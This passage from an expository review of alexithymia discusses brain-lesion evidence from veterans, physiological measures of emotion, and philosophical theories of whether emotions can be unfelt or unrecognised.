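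Hobson, Hogeveen and colleagues, in *Language and alexithymia*, then looked for effects of damage to two language areas in the same 162 veterans. Broca's area, in the lower part of the frontal lobe, is important for producing speech, and Wernicke's area, in the temporal lobe, is more closely associated with understanding it. The researchers first adjusted the TAS-20 scores for depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. The table gives the adjusted averages in standard deviations, with damage averaged over the two sides of the brain.

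| Loss of Broca's area | Veterans | TAS-20 total | Difficulty identifying feelings | Difficulty describing feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head injury | 33 | −0.03 | −0.27 | 0.09 |
| Head injury, none lost | 68 | −0.12 | 0.01 | −0.12 |
| Head injury, under 15% lost | 51 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Head injury, 15% or more lost | 10 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The ten veterans with the most damage to Broca's area had much more trouble identifying their feelings than any other group. The difference between groups accounted for 7.5% of the variance in scores on this subscale, and for 12% when the researchers considered only the part of Broca's area most involved in the meaning of words. Damage to Wernicke's area made no difference.

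Together, the three injured groups average 0.00 on the total, almost the same as the uninjured veterans. After accounting for distress, a head wound in itself doesn't seem to have made these veterans more alexithymic overall. Distress may therefore explain part of the high rates in the other studies, although crashes and falls also cause more widespread damage.

The two analyses of the veterans don't provide independent evidence for two causes. The anterior insula lies deeper than Broca's area, so a projectile that reached the insula had usually passed through Broca's area. Insula damage correlated at 0.84 with damage to the part of Broca's area concerned with meaning, and every veteran who had lost 15% or more of that part had also lost some of the insula. When Hobson and colleagues entered both in one analysis, damage to Broca's area still predicted the total score and insula damage did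 not, but neither reliably predicted difficulty identifying feelings. Because the two kinds of damage overlap so much, these results depend on the few people in whom they differ. Hogeveen's finding could therefore be partly due to damage to Broca's area, and Hobson's partly due to damage to the insula.

Hobson and colleagues also searched the whole brain for places where damage was associated with difficulty identifying feelings. They found a wide network that included the insula and the anterior cingulate on both sides. However, at each point they compared veterans with damage there to uninjured veterans, not to veterans with brain damage elsewhere. On average, the injured veterans scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than the uninjured ones on difficulty identifying feelings. A general effect of head injury could therefore have produced the association in many places, so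 this search is only weak evidence about the anterior cingulate specifically.

### Naming an igloo and naming a feeling

The veterans had also taken two language tests that had nothing to do with emotion. In one, they named degraded line drawings of objects such as an igloo or a sphinx. In the other, they followed spoken instructions, such as putting a blue circle on a white square.

Most of the veterans did nearly perfectly, so Hobson and colleagues compared the few who did badly with everyone else. The seven who were worst at naming objects averaged 1.18 for difficulty identifying feelings, compared with −0.06 for the others. Those who had been bad at naming objects about twenty years earlier also reported more difficulty identifying feelings, though this result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Trouble following instructions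 was not reliably linked to alexithymia, but only three veterans had such trouble on the most recent test, too few to rule out a link.

Trouble with one's own feelings probably wouldn't make someone unable to name an igloo. Hobson and colleagues argue that naming a feeling and naming an object both require a person to activate a concept and then find the word for it. They suggest that a patient may keep her knowledge of emotions but have trouble retrieving it or selecting the right part of it. She would have the concept of anger but be unable to use it when she was angry. But the same problem should also make it harder for her to say that a friend is angry, so it wouldn't explain a failure limited to her own feelings.

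The veterans who were bad at naming objects did not have reliably more difficulty describing their feelings. This is odd, because describing feelings seems to depend more directly on finding words. Lee and colleagues' meta-analysis found the same pattern. However, only seven of the veterans were bad at naming objects, so a moderate difference would be easy to miss. The sixteen veterans with the most damage to the part of Broca's area concerned with meaning did report more trouble describing feelings than injured veterans without damage there.

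### Whether the patients kept their emotion concepts

Most of these veterans took the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test of emotional intelligence, which tests what people know about emotions in general and doesn't ask them to judge their own emotional abilities. Among the 135 who took it, those with more alexithymia were slightly worse at perceiving emotions (correlation −0.18) and at understanding them (−0.24). Hobson and colleagues cite this as evidence that the TAS-20 is valid in this group. The correlations also suggest that the veterans' difficulty extended beyond their own feelings.

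The correlations are small enough that, if scores follow a bell curve, about three in ten people whose alexithymia was two standard deviations above average would still understand emotions better than the average veteran. But Hobson and colleagues give only the correlations for everyone tested. They don't give separate emotion-understanding scores for the ten veterans with extensive damage to Broca's area, or for those with extensive damage to the insula. Those scores would show whether the veterans whose wounds seem to have made them alexithymic had kept their emotion concepts.

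Of the head injury studies in the review, only the one by Neumann and colleagues appears to have tested both alexithymia and recognition of others' emotions. The 60 patients were more often alexithymic than 60 healthy people and worse at recognising emotions from faces and voices. Alexithymia, especially externally oriented thinking, was associated with poorer recognition. Wood and colleagues found that patients with higher TAS-20 scores had poorer verbal abilities. Both results are consistent with a loss that goes beyond applying emotion concepts to one's own feelings, though neither study directly tested what the patients knew about emotion words.

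*Neuroimaging and Psychometric Assessment of Mild Cognitive Impairment After Traumatic Brain Injury* describes a meta-analysis which estimates that 13% to 39% of people with moderate to severe injuries have significant difficulty recognising emotions in faces. If 58% of the same people were alexithymic, as in Wood's sample, at least about a third of the alexithymic people would have no such difficulty. If only 32% were alexithymic, as in Henry's sample, all of them might have it. We therefore can't tell from group rates how often the two problems occur separately.

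Individual cases could show whether a brain injury can leave people with emotion concepts they no longer apply to their own feelings, if researchers tested enough abilities. Becerra and colleagues described a 21-year-old who developed something very like alexithymia after damage to the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides. They suggested that acquired cases may involve a purer loss of emotional awareness, without the long-standing personality problems that often accompany lifelong alexithymia. Another published case, a 46-year-old woman with a TAS-20 score of 63, is less useful because she was injured in childhood and may not have learned many emotion concepts before then.

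The TAS-20 may miss people who don't notice their own difficulty, and this is more of a worry after a brain injury. Spikman, Milders and colleagues (2013), in *Deficits in Facial Emotion Recognition Indicate Behavioral Changes and Impaired Self-Awareness*, note that many patients describe themselves too favourably because the injury has impaired their self-awareness. But a patient who remembers knowing what she felt can compare how she is now with how she was before, which Jane could not do.

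Alexithymia doesn't always come with a general lack of insight. Spalletta and colleagues studied 50 people with strokes on the right side of the brain, some of whom didn't realise that they were paralysed or failed to notice things on one side. These problems often accompanied alexithymia, but some patients had only one of them.

### A man who lost most of his insula

One patient's case complicates the idea that people need the insula to know how they feel. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, tested a 55-year-old man known as Roger. A viral infection at 28 had destroyed 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala, another region important for emotion. It left him with severe amnesia, but his language and intelligence were normal.

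The researchers put Roger's hand in water at 0 °C, behind a curtain and without telling him whether the water would be warm or cold. They did this on four separate days. His pain rating reached the maximum of 10 on three days and 8.7 on the fourth. He pulled his hand out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men, who were mostly much younger. In warm water, he reported almost no pain.

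Roger could also explain the difference between how strong a pain is and how much it bothers someone. He therefore had the concept of pain and applied it to himself. His face, voice and bodily responses also showed pain, so he probably didn't base his ratings only on knowing that such cold water ought to hurt, the way Jane knew that she ought to be sad at a funeral.

Pain is easier to identify than most emotions. Someone with a hand in icy water doesn't have to decide whether she is angry, ashamed or disappointed, so Roger could have been alexithymic even though he was able to report pain. His brain also had 27 years to adapt, and a small piece of his left anterior insula survived, though it seemed disconnected from the rest of the brain. His case is evidence against the claim that nobody can recognise an unpleasant state in themselves without a working insula, but insula damage could still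 make emotions harder to identify.

### Separate routes to the same symptom

The lesion studies make it likely that damage to the region containing Broca's area and the anterior insula can cause alexithymia in someone who didn't have it before. They don't yet show that damage to language and damage to interoception are separate causes. The two kinds of damage occurred together in the veterans, and Hobson and colleagues had no measure of how well the veterans perceived their bodies, so they inferred impaired interoception from the location of the damage. They also acknowledge that one impairment could lead to the other, since someone who loses the words for her bodily states may become worse at telling those states apart.

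Some evidence from stroke patients suggests that losing language isn't the only way a brain injury can lead to alexithymia. In a study of 48 patients, Spalletta and colleagues found alexithymia more often after damage to the right side of the brain than after damage to the left, which is usually more important for language. But people who lose most of their language after a left-sided stroke can't easily fill in a questionnaire, so a study like this may miss the patients in whom language loss is most likely to contribute to alexithymia.

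The two routes are easier to tell apart in frontotemporal dementia, a disease that gradually destroys the frontal and temporal lobes. Hobson and colleagues compare two forms of it. In *semantic dementia*, patients lose their knowledge of what words mean, which can explain why they do badly on tests of emotion. In the *behavioural variant*, patients do badly on such tests even when their language is normal. They also react less to pain and keep eating when full, which suggests poor interoception.

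These tests mostly concern other people's emotions, so they don't show that either group has kept its emotion concepts and lost only the ability to apply them to their own feelings. Patients with semantic dementia almost certainly haven't kept the concepts, because the disease destroys their knowledge of words in general. Those with the behavioural variant are better candidates, but to fit the pattern they would have to recognise emotions in others normally, and as a group they don't.

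## Whether the emotion is unfelt or felt but not recognised

None of the cases so far settles what goes on in someone who shows signs of an emotion and denies having it, as Jane did when her eyes filled with tears. Suppose that a man sees his daughter off at the airport before she moves abroad. On the way back to the car, his eyes water and his throat tightens. His wife asks whether he is sad, and he sincerely says no. There are at least three ways to understand him:

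- No emotion occurs. Tiredness made his eyes water, or his body produced only a fragment of a response.
- He is sad, but the sadness isn't conscious. It may affect what he does, for instance by making him avoid her empty room, but he doesn't feel it.
- He has a conscious feeling, such as a heaviness in his chest, but doesn't recognise it as sadness. He may think he is catching a cold.

If no emotion occurs, the man is right that he isn't sad, and he has no sadness to apply the concept to. If he is sad but doesn't feel it, or feels it but doesn't recognise it, he is wrong about himself, however well he understands what sadness is. These last two cases are hard to tell apart because he may notice his tight throat in either. If a tight throat is part of what sadness feels like, he feels some of his sadness without recognising it, but if it is only a side effect, he may feel none.

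### The comparison with blindsight

Jane compared her condition to blindsight. Patients with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex, which receives signals from the eyes. When a researcher asks them to guess where an object is in the blind part of their visual field, or whether it is moving, they do better than chance. Some visual information must reach other parts of the brain and guide their answers without giving them any experience of seeing.

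Lane, Ahern and colleagues (1997), in *Is alexithymia the emotional equivalent of blindsight?*, proposed that something like blindsight happens with emotions. In this account, structures deep in the brain generate an emotional response, which shows in the person's body and behaviour, but they communicate poorly with the parts of the cortex needed for awareness of it, especially the anterior cingulate. The proposal drew on evidence that people with higher emotional awareness had more activity in the upper part of the anterior cingulate during emotional arousal. The connections might be weak because they were little used in childhood, either because the person's parents didn't respond to her feelings or because she avoided those feelings herself.

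Later evidence about the anterior cingulate is mixed. Lane and colleagues (2015) cite patients whose feelings became blunted after damage in and near it. They also report that some brain-imaging studies using the TAS-20 link alexithymia to more activity there, while others link it to less. They attribute this inconsistency to the scale's overlap with distress.

The comparison with blindsight has important limits. A researcher testing for blindsight knows what is on the screen and can count the correct guesses, but nobody has such a record of a person's emotions. The man at the airport could also guess from the occasion alone that he was sad, whereas the blindsight patient can't infer the answer from context.

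A fairer test would provoke an emotion without letting the person know the cause. LeDoux and Brown (2017) describe such experiments in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*. Threatening pictures shown too briefly for people to notice still produce bodily reactions, as do threats shown in the blind area of a blindsight patient's vision, but neither group reports fear. Unlike the man, who knows that his daughter has gone, these people don't know that there is anything to fear.

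*The body as a (muffled) sound box for emotion*, a thesis on alexithymia, says that an emotionally aroused alexithymic person typically answers either that he feels nothing or that he doesn't know how he feels. The first answer fits the comparison with blindsight, but the second suggests that he does feel something, so a different comparison suits it better.

### Affective agnosia and affective anomia

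Freud, then a neurologist, coined "agnosia" in 1891 for patients who perceive an object but don't recognise it. He thought naming an object took three steps: perceiving it, connecting the perception with a mental representation of that kind of object, and finding the word. A patient with visual agnosia may see a corkscrew well enough to draw it but have no idea what it is for. A patient with anomia fails only at the last step, and can open a bottle with the corkscrew but struggles to name it.

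Lane and colleagues apply this distinction to emotion, with the body's response in place of the object. Someone with *affective anomia* knows what she is feeling but can't find the word. Someone with *affective agnosia* can't mentally represent what she is feeling, so she can't name it or use knowledge of it to decide what to do. They describe three ways affective agnosia could arise.

| Where the process fails | What the person would notice |
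|---|---|
| Agnosia: separate sensations don't combine into a pattern | A stomach ache and tense muscles that seem unrelated |
| Agnosia: the pattern doesn't activate an emotion concept | A bodily state, perhaps mistaken for an illness |
| Agnosia: the concept becomes active but stays unconscious | A bodily state without emotional meaning |
| Anomia: the concept is conscious but the word is missing | An emotion that she recognises but can't name |

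The change from the 1997 proposal is larger than the new name suggests. According to Lane and colleagues, only part of the earliest stage of vision survives in blindsight, so the patient doesn't experience seeing the object. In the form of agnosia where a pattern fails to activate a concept, the patient experiences the pattern clearly. The comparison with blindsight therefore favours an unconscious emotion, while the comparison with agnosia mostly favours a conscious bodily feeling that the person doesn't recognise.

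An unconscious emotion is still possible if the emotion concept is active but unconscious. Lane and colleagues suggest that the concept could still have priming effects. If the concept of sadness was active in the man at the airport, he might recognise the word "grief" unusually quickly while denying that he was sad. This would be useful evidence, but his knowledge that partings are sad could also activate the concept. The priming effect would therefore have to be stronger than it would be after he watched a stranger say goodbye.

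Agnosia also usually affects one sense at a time. Somebody who can't recognise a friend's face may recognise her voice, and so must still know who she is. By analogy, a woman with affective agnosia could have an intact concept of sadness and recognise it in a friend's face, but not from the sensations in her own body. But Lane and colleagues describe the condition as a deficit in representing emotion concepts. They trace it to a failure to develop the ability to represent mental states, and they think people use the same ability for their own mental states and other people's. A person with that deficit should have trouble recognising her friend's sadness as well.

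The TAS-20 can't separate agnosia from anomia, because people with either could agree that they have trouble finding words for their feelings. In a 2020 paper, Lane and colleagues treated alexithymia as a spectrum of deficits, including affective agnosia. If they are right, the three readings of the man at the airport could each be true of different people with alexithymia.

### Measuring the body and the feeling together

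Researchers can compare what a person's body does with what she reports. The pattern they find favours some readings over others.

| Bodily response | Reported feeling | What the pattern favours |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Weak | An emotion that is unconscious or not recognised |
| Weak | Weak | No emotion, or only part of one |
| Weak | Normal | A feeling that doesn't depend on the body, or a report based on the situation |
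| Normal or excessive | Strong | A conscious feeling, which she may not recognise |

In *Intact Physiological Response To Arousal With Impaired Emotional Recognition In Alexithymia*, Stone and Nielson measured heart rate, skin conductance and the reported intensity of emotion. They found normal bodily responses and poor recognition of emotion, as the comparison with blindsight predicts. But a person who felt a great deal and couldn't tell what it was would also recognise her emotions poorly, so the result doesn't show that the emotions were unconscious.

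Other studies found that the body responds weakly. De Zorzi, Martínez-Velázquez and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiated impact of social and non-social content in Alexithymia*, cite experiments in which alexithymic people's skin conductance responded less than other people's while they prepared or gave a speech. Their heart rates mostly didn't differ. This may be because only the sympathetic nerves, which prepare the body for action, control sweating, while both they and the parasympathetic nerves, which calm the body, control the heart.

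People who respond weakly to stress aren't necessarily calm. *Links among emotional awareness, somatic awareness and autonomic homeostatic processing* reports a fairly consistent finding that alexithymic people have higher skin conductance at rest but respond less to stress. For example, somebody whose skin conductance rises from 6 to 6.5 microsiemens has a higher level throughout but a smaller response than somebody who goes from 4 to 5. She might notice little change because her body's response was small.

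This distinction affects how to read *Skin Conductance as an Index of Alexithymic Traits in the General Population* (Hickman, Keating and colleagues, 2021). In the study, 35 people, most of whom were not alexithymic, rated their arousal after viewing each of 60 emotional and neutral pictures. People with higher average skin conductance had higher TAS-20 scores, and adding skin conductance to the analysis explained a further 19% of the variance in those scores. But the average came from the level during each picture, not the change the picture caused, so the more alexithymic participants may simply have been more tense throughout.

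Hickman and colleagues also calculated how closely each person's arousal ratings followed her skin conductance from picture to picture, and found that this match was unrelated to alexithymia. An earlier study by Gaigg and colleagues, whose sample was more alexithymic and half autistic, had found a weaker match in people with more alexithymia. Hickman's measure may have been too noisy to detect this. The correlation between ratings and skin conductance averaged only 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.16 between people. With 60 pictures each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.13.

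The near-zero average comes mostly from people with ordinary TAS-20 scores, whose skin conductance barely predicted how aroused they would report being. LeDoux and Brown similarly point out that feelings of fear are poorly correlated with bodily responses to threats. A woman whose reports don't match her skin conductance is therefore not unusual, and may not have any emotions she is unaware of.

The fear-conditioning study *Reduced anticipation of negative emotional events in alexithymia* found a mismatch that the comparison with blindsight doesn't predict. In such experiments, people learn that a signal comes before something unpleasant, and their skin conductance normally rises when the signal appears. The highly alexithymic participants had a weaker bodily response in anticipation but reported as much fear and anxiety as the others. They may have been just as afraid, or they may have reported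 the fear that such a signal ought to cause, as Jane knew what she should feel at a funeral.

In some studies, alexithymic people report more feeling than their bodily reactions would predict. *Regulation of emotions during experimental stress in alexithymia* describes two groups with nearly identical bodily activity, but the highly alexithymic group reported more negative feeling, however demanding the situation was. In other studies, alexithymic people's bodies react more strongly than other people's. *Relationship between interoceptive sensibility and somatoform disorders* summarises work by Kano and colleagues, in which people high in alexithymia had more anxiety and adrenaline than others during stimulation of their internal organs.

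To explain excessive reactions, Lane and colleagues suggest that a person who doesn't recognise a racing heart as anxiety may take it for a sign of danger, which makes her heart race more. This fits the view that she consciously feels the anxiety but doesn't recognise it. It fits less well with the smaller responses to stress found in other studies.

People who report a lot of anxiety and negative feeling clearly have plenty of conscious feelings. Many people with high TAS-20 scores therefore seem to fit the third reading better than the second. But the scale's overlap with distress makes this result more likely.

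Some researchers conclude that the body and reported feelings are "decoupled" in alexithymia. *Alexithymia modulates the experience of the rubber hand illusion* supports this theory but acknowledges that people overestimate their responses in some studies and underestimate them in others. Because either result would confirm the theory, it doesn't predict much. It also doesn't distinguish an emotion that someone doesn't feel from one that they feel more strongly than their bodily response would suggest.

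*Emotion response disconcordance among trauma-exposed adults* illustrates how hard it is to tell whether an emotion is unfelt or unrecognised. Alexithymia had no reliable effect on skin responses during a neutral script and a script about trauma. The match between response and report changed from one script to the other in people low in alexithymia, but not in those high in it. However, the two groups were far apart on the neutral script, with average scores of 2.57 and −0.21, even though there was least emotion to recognise there.

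Whether people with alexithymia show a bodily response can also depend on the material and the measure. De Zorzi and colleagues compared people who mainly have trouble identifying and describing feelings, people who mainly have little fantasy and emotional reactivity, and a non-alexithymic group. They measured the temperature of the nose, which falls when the sympathetic nerves narrow its blood vessels. In people who had trouble identifying feelings, the nose cooled in response to pictures without people in them, while the low-fantasy group showed the opposite pattern. Only the non-alexithymic group's heart rhythm changed in response to emotional pictures of people. Each group had only 14 to 16 people, so these differences need to be replicated, but they suggest that a single measure can't establish whether someone's body is generally unresponsive.

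Even a perfect measure of arousal wouldn't show which emotion a person had. The comparison group in Jane's case had the same average skin response to pleasant and unpleasant pictures. If the man at the airport sweated, he could have been sad, relieved or worried about the traffic.

### Rosenthal's theory of conscious states

Whether the man could be sad without feeling it depends partly on what makes a mental state conscious. The philosopher David Rosenthal, the leading higher-order theorist, holds that a state is conscious only if one is aware of being in it. The theory is called "higher-order" because it requires a mental state about another mental state. *A First Principles Approach to Subjective Experience* explains this with vision. In its example, the brain first represents, without any awareness, what the eyes take in, and the person sees consciously only when the brain also represents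 her as seeing. A blindsight patient would have the first representation without the second.

For Rosenthal, the second state is a thought, such as "I am sad". The person usually isn't aware of having this thought, and she doesn't have to examine her feelings deliberately to have it. Brown, Lau and LeDoux add in *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness* that in Rosenthal's version the thought arises automatically and doesn't seem to come from inference.

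The condition about inference matters for alexithymia. Suppose the man's wife points out his wet eyes and persuades him that he must be sad. He now thinks "I am sad", but he believes it on the evidence, as he might believe it about a stranger. On Rosenthal's theory, this thought doesn't make his sadness conscious. A thought that his brain produces from his tight throat and the empty seat beside him could do so, provided that he doesn't seem to himself to be working out what he feels.

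It follows that the man needs the concept of sadness to be conscious of his state as sadness, because he can't think that he is sad without it. But having the concept isn't enough, because he might apply it to his wife and to characters in films and still not think that he is sad himself.

The theory also clearly distinguishes an unconscious emotion from an unrecognised one. According to the theory, what the man's state is like for him depends on how he represents it. If he has no thought about the state, his sadness is unconscious. If he thinks of it only as feeling unwell, he is conscious of it as a bad bodily feeling but not as sadness.

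Higher-order theorists disagree about whether concepts are necessary. Brown and colleagues report that some appeal to innate concepts, others think simple concepts are enough, and some doubt that concepts are required at all. One reason for doubt is that if concepts were required, conscious experience might take more thinking than animals and infants can do. A coarse concept may also be enough for a coarse experience, in which case someone who could think only "I feel bad" would consciously feel bad, but not specifically sad or ashamed.

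### Emotions that include the self

LeDoux and Brown's theory is about emotions in particular. They mainly discuss fear, which they define as the conscious feeling one has when in danger. When a woman sees a snake at her feet, circuits centred on the amygdala make her freeze and her heart race. LeDoux and Brown call these *defensive survival circuits* and argue that they influence the feeling of fear but don't produce it.

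Meanwhile, her visual cortex represents the snake, and her brain combines this with what she remembers about snakes. The result is unconscious until a further representation of it makes her aware that there is a dangerous snake. To feel afraid, she must also represent herself as the one in danger, a requirement LeDoux and Brown summarise as "No self, no emotion".

She also draws on an *emotion schema*, her stored knowledge about fear, including what is harmful, how the body reacts, and how she and other people cope. A schema is much like an emotion concept, but it also includes her own memories. A few matching signs, such as a racing heart, can activate the whole schema. Children learn these schemas and, with experience, come to distinguish fright from dread or panic.

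On this theory, having a stored schema for an emotion isn't enough to have the emotion. The schema may stay inactive, or the person may activate it without including herself in it. LeDoux and Brown distinguish awareness of facts from awareness that involves the self, and Jane's knowledge that a funeral is a sad occasion seems to be the first kind. She could understand that people were sad, and that she was supposed to be, without representing the loss as her own.

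LeDoux and Brown conclude that there are no unconscious emotions. If the woman isn't aware of being afraid, her racing heart is a response to danger, but she isn't afraid. They also hold that people can't be mistaken about which emotion they are feeling. So on their view, the man at the airport is right that he isn't sad. His body has responded to his daughter's departure, but that response isn't an emotion, and a heaviness he experiences only as a cold isn't a feeling of sadness.

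LeDoux and Brown disagree with Lane and Rosenthal partly about how to use emotion words. All of them accept that the brain and body can respond without the person feeling an emotion, but LeDoux and Brown reserve words such as "fear" for the feeling. If Lane is right that emotional meaning can be active outside awareness, they also disagree about the facts. Besides involving bodily reactions, the man's unconscious state would then represent his loss as sad and affect his thinking accordingly.

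Their theory also limits how much a weak bodily response can explain. LeDoux and Brown think a person can fear death or the meaninglessness of life without any response from the survival circuits. If so, low arousal might weaken Jane's emotions but wouldn't by itself prevent them. To have no emotions, she would also have to fail to activate the relevant schemas or fail to include herself in them.

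### Feeling without a thought about it

First-order theories hold that a person can have a feeling without a further mental state about it. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes having an experience from being able to think about and report it, which would allow a person to have an experience that she doesn't notice or mention. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held that circuits deep in the brains of humans and other mammals produce raw feelings such as fear, and that the cortex lets people reflect on them afterwards.

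On this view, the man at the airport could feel sad while sincerely denying it. He wouldn't need the concept of sadness to feel it, only to recognise it. This allows the strongest form of the third reading, in which he feels sadness itself and not just a vague discomfort.

One argument that an emotion can be felt without being recognised is that animals seem to have feelings. *The Affective Core of the Self*, a commentary sympathetic to Panksepp, objects that LeDoux and Brown's account would limit emotions to humans. It cites the similar emotional circuits Panksepp found in different mammals, and argues that an experience is already pleasant or unpleasant before the human cortex interprets it. LeDoux and Brown accept that other mammals have these circuits but see no good evidence that the circuits alone produce feelings, even in humans.

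They also find it hard to imagine what an experience would be like for someone wholly unaware of it, and argue that the claim that such experiences occur is difficult to test. The difficulty is real, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Higher-order theories, for their part, don't easily explain why representing an unfelt state should make anyone feel anything. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a review of LeDoux's recent book of that name, asks why such re-representation isn't just more cognition.

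### Whether any result decides between the theories

In some experiments, people respond physically to threats they can't see and report no fear. This apparent absence of feeling fits the higher-order view but doesn't confirm it, because the experiments rely on people's reports to establish that they felt nothing. Block could reply that they felt something to which they had no access, and Lane that they had an unconscious emotion.

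LeDoux and Brown cite more informative studies, in which damage to the amygdala disrupted people's bodily responses to threats but left them able to feel afraid. This is good evidence that fear doesn't depend on the amygdala alone. It doesn't refute first-order theories in general, because other circuits beneath the cortex could produce the raw feeling.

Alexithymia could in principle also test where feelings come from. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks that basic feelings come from the brain's representation of bodily responses, so people who represent those responses poorly should feel less. LeDoux and Brown reply that findings from alexithymia mostly show differences in how much people feel, which would fit with bodily signals only adjusting feelings that arise elsewhere. The fear-conditioning result supports their view, since the participants' bodies responded less but their reported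 fear was normal. However, the evidence is weaker because the participants could have based their reports on what the signal meant.

Better measures of how well people judge their own emotions might help, but a low score wouldn't show whether a person had misjudged a feeling or had no feeling to judge. *Exploring quantitative measures in metacognition of emotion* states that no earlier experiment had been designed to capture people's awareness of their own emotional experience, as higher-order theory describes it, and offers a way to measure it.

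If the man at the airport learned to recognise sadness and later said that he had been sad that day after all, his report would not necessarily settle the matter. A first-order theorist would take him to be naming a feeling he had at the time, but LeDoux and Brown could answer that he had applied a new schema to an old memory. According to Lane and colleagues, recognising an emotion probably also changes both how it feels and how the body responds. So even if he realised at the next departure that he was sad, what he then felt might not be what he had felt when he said no.

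## What self-application needs besides the concept

*Affective Ignorance* (Jäger, 2009) retells a story by William Lyons about a man called O'Reilly at a university curriculum meeting. A colleague, Macdonald, proposes that the central texts of the first-year course should all be by Existentialists. O'Reilly is so absorbed in the discussion that he doesn't notice how angry he is getting. He realises only later, when Macdonald tells him there was no need to get so heated and he overhears someone else wondering why he got so angry.

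O'Reilly presumably knows what anger is and would have recognised it in Macdonald. But to judge during the meeting that he was angry himself, he needed at least five other things:

- A state to report. If he was only enjoying a loud argument, he was right not to think he was angry.
- A signal of that state, such as a hot face or an urge to interrupt.
- Attention to the signal. O'Reilly's attention was on the reading list.
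- A learned link from the signal to the concept. Without one, he might notice his hot face and open a window.
- Readiness to judge. He might suspect that he was angry but not conclude it, because he distrusted his impressions or thought it absurd to lose his temper over a reading list.

O'Reilly seems to have lacked only attention, and a question during the meeting might have been enough to make him notice. Jane had already noticed her wet eyes and trembling jaw when the doctor asked whether she was sad, but she still said no.

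### Seven components of identifying an emotion

In *The process of emotion identification*, Morie, Crowley and colleagues (2022) divide the process into seven components and suggest that deficits in different components may contribute to alexithymia. The table applies each component to the judgement "I am angry", and the last column gives the expected result if only that component failed.

| Component | What it contributes | What to expect if it fails |
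|---|---|---|
| Baseline mood | A background against which anger stands out | She is tense all day and doesn't notice when anger adds to it |
| Monitoring | Checking how she is | She misses her anger until someone asks, then identifies it |
| Physiological responses | Bodily changes to detect | Instruments record little, and she says she feels nothing |
| Interoception | Perceiving those changes | Instruments record a normal response that she doesn't notice |
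| Past emotional experience and metacognition | Knowing what her anger is usually like and how far to trust her impressions | She notices a hot face and clenched hands but thinks she is ill, or can't decide |
| Context | Information about what caused the changes | She notices her racing heart but takes it for fear, having missed the insult |
| Labelling | The word | She knows how she feels and acts on it, but needs a list to find the word |

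Baseline mood and context are additions to the five requirements in O'Reilly's case. Context helps a person interpret a racing heart, but it can also let her work out what she feels when every other source of information has failed. If she reads situations well, neither she nor her friends may notice that the other components aren't working.

Jane doesn't fit any single row. Her small skin responses suggest a weak physiological response. She also scored much better when she could choose from a list, which suggests some trouble with labelling. But her tears suggest that she sometimes failed to connect a noticeable response with the right emotion.

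A model with seven components allows 127 combinations of failure, so it can fit almost any patient after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to measure the components separately in the same people and predict who would misjudge their emotions, and when. The TAS-20 would not be enough, because it can't even separate affective agnosia from affective anomia.

The attention-appraisal model makes fewer distinctions. Shafai, chief science officer of AIDE Canada, describes it as a sequence from situation to attention, appraisal and response. When the situation is a person's own emotional reaction, she has to attend to it and then appraise it to decide which emotion it is. Externally oriented thinking would most naturally affect attention, and difficulty identifying feelings would affect appraisal. But someone who can't perceive her heartbeat and someone who misinterprets it might both have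 trouble with appraisal, and they would need different help.

### Whether an emotion always reveals itself

Neither model would be needed if having an emotion were enough to know about it. Many philosophers have held something close to this. Roderick Chisholm, for example, claimed that anyone who is sad, and considers whether he is sad, is certain that he is. Jäger argues that such views are false, and begins by separating two principles. Applied to anger, they are:

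- *Self-intimation*: if a person is angry, she believes that she is, and if she isn't angry, she believes that she isn't.
- *Infallibility*: if she believes that she is angry, she is, and if she believes that she isn't, she isn't.

Self-intimation implies infallibility for anyone who doesn't believe contradictions. Suppose a woman believes she is angry but isn't. By self-intimation, she must also believe she isn't angry, so she believes a contradiction. The same is true if she is angry but believes she isn't. One otherwise consistent person who is wrong about her anger is therefore enough to refute both principles.

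Jäger offers alexithymia as such a refutation, but the evidence he cites doesn't establish it. He calls the 1996 study that used the Perception of Affect Task direct evidence that alexithymic people lack adequate beliefs about their own emotions. But the task measures how well they recognise emotions in others, so it doesn't directly test whether they are right about their own.

Another of Jäger's arguments works better for alexithymia, though he makes it about people in general. A person is either angry or not, so self-intimation requires her to believe one or the other. Yet people often say, apparently sincerely, that they don't know whether they are anxious or jealous. If their reports about their own minds deserve special trust, so does the report that they don't know. An alexithymic man who says "I don't know if I'm angry" is therefore a counterexample to self-intimation, whether or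 not he is angry.

A person may sometimes answer "I don't know" when asked what she feels because the feeling itself is indefinite. In *Self-Knowing Interpreters*, Coliva considers an itch that borders on pain. A person may waver between the two words because the sensation is indefinite, and then she isn't missing any further fact. An upset could likewise fall somewhere between anger and disappointment. But this is an unlikely explanation for someone who gives that answer about most of her feelings while other people can usually name theirs.

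Jäger also cites experiments in which people's reports of their feelings didn't match their physical reactions. In one, by Evans and Johnson, workers who spent three hours in a simulated office with low-intensity noise showed more physiological and behavioural signs of stress than those in a quiet office, but they didn't report feeling more tense, worried or frustrated. Other experiments included people with a repressive coping style, which Jane's questionnaires suggested she had. These people reacted physically to upsetting material at least as strongly as the comparison groups did, yet reported little or no distress.

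A critic could object that a stressed body isn't an emotion. Jäger replies that openly anxious people in the repression experiments had similar bodily reactions and did say they were anxious. Anyone who denies that the repressors were anxious therefore has to explain what else was happening to them. The demand is reasonable, but it doesn't prove his conclusion, because two people can have the same heart rate and different emotions.

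The philosopher Anthony Hatzimoysis argues that alexithymia doesn't show that emotions can be unconscious, because a person can be aware of an experience without knowing its cause or being able to conceptualise it and put it into words. Jäger accepts this point about experiences but replies that an alexithymic woman may be fully aware of feeling hot and agitated and still not know that she is angry. Hatzimoysis's objection would succeed only if anger were nothing more than that experience. If anger also involves, say, judging that someone has wronged her, she can be aware of the experience without knowing that she is angry.

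### Knowing an emotion by how it feels

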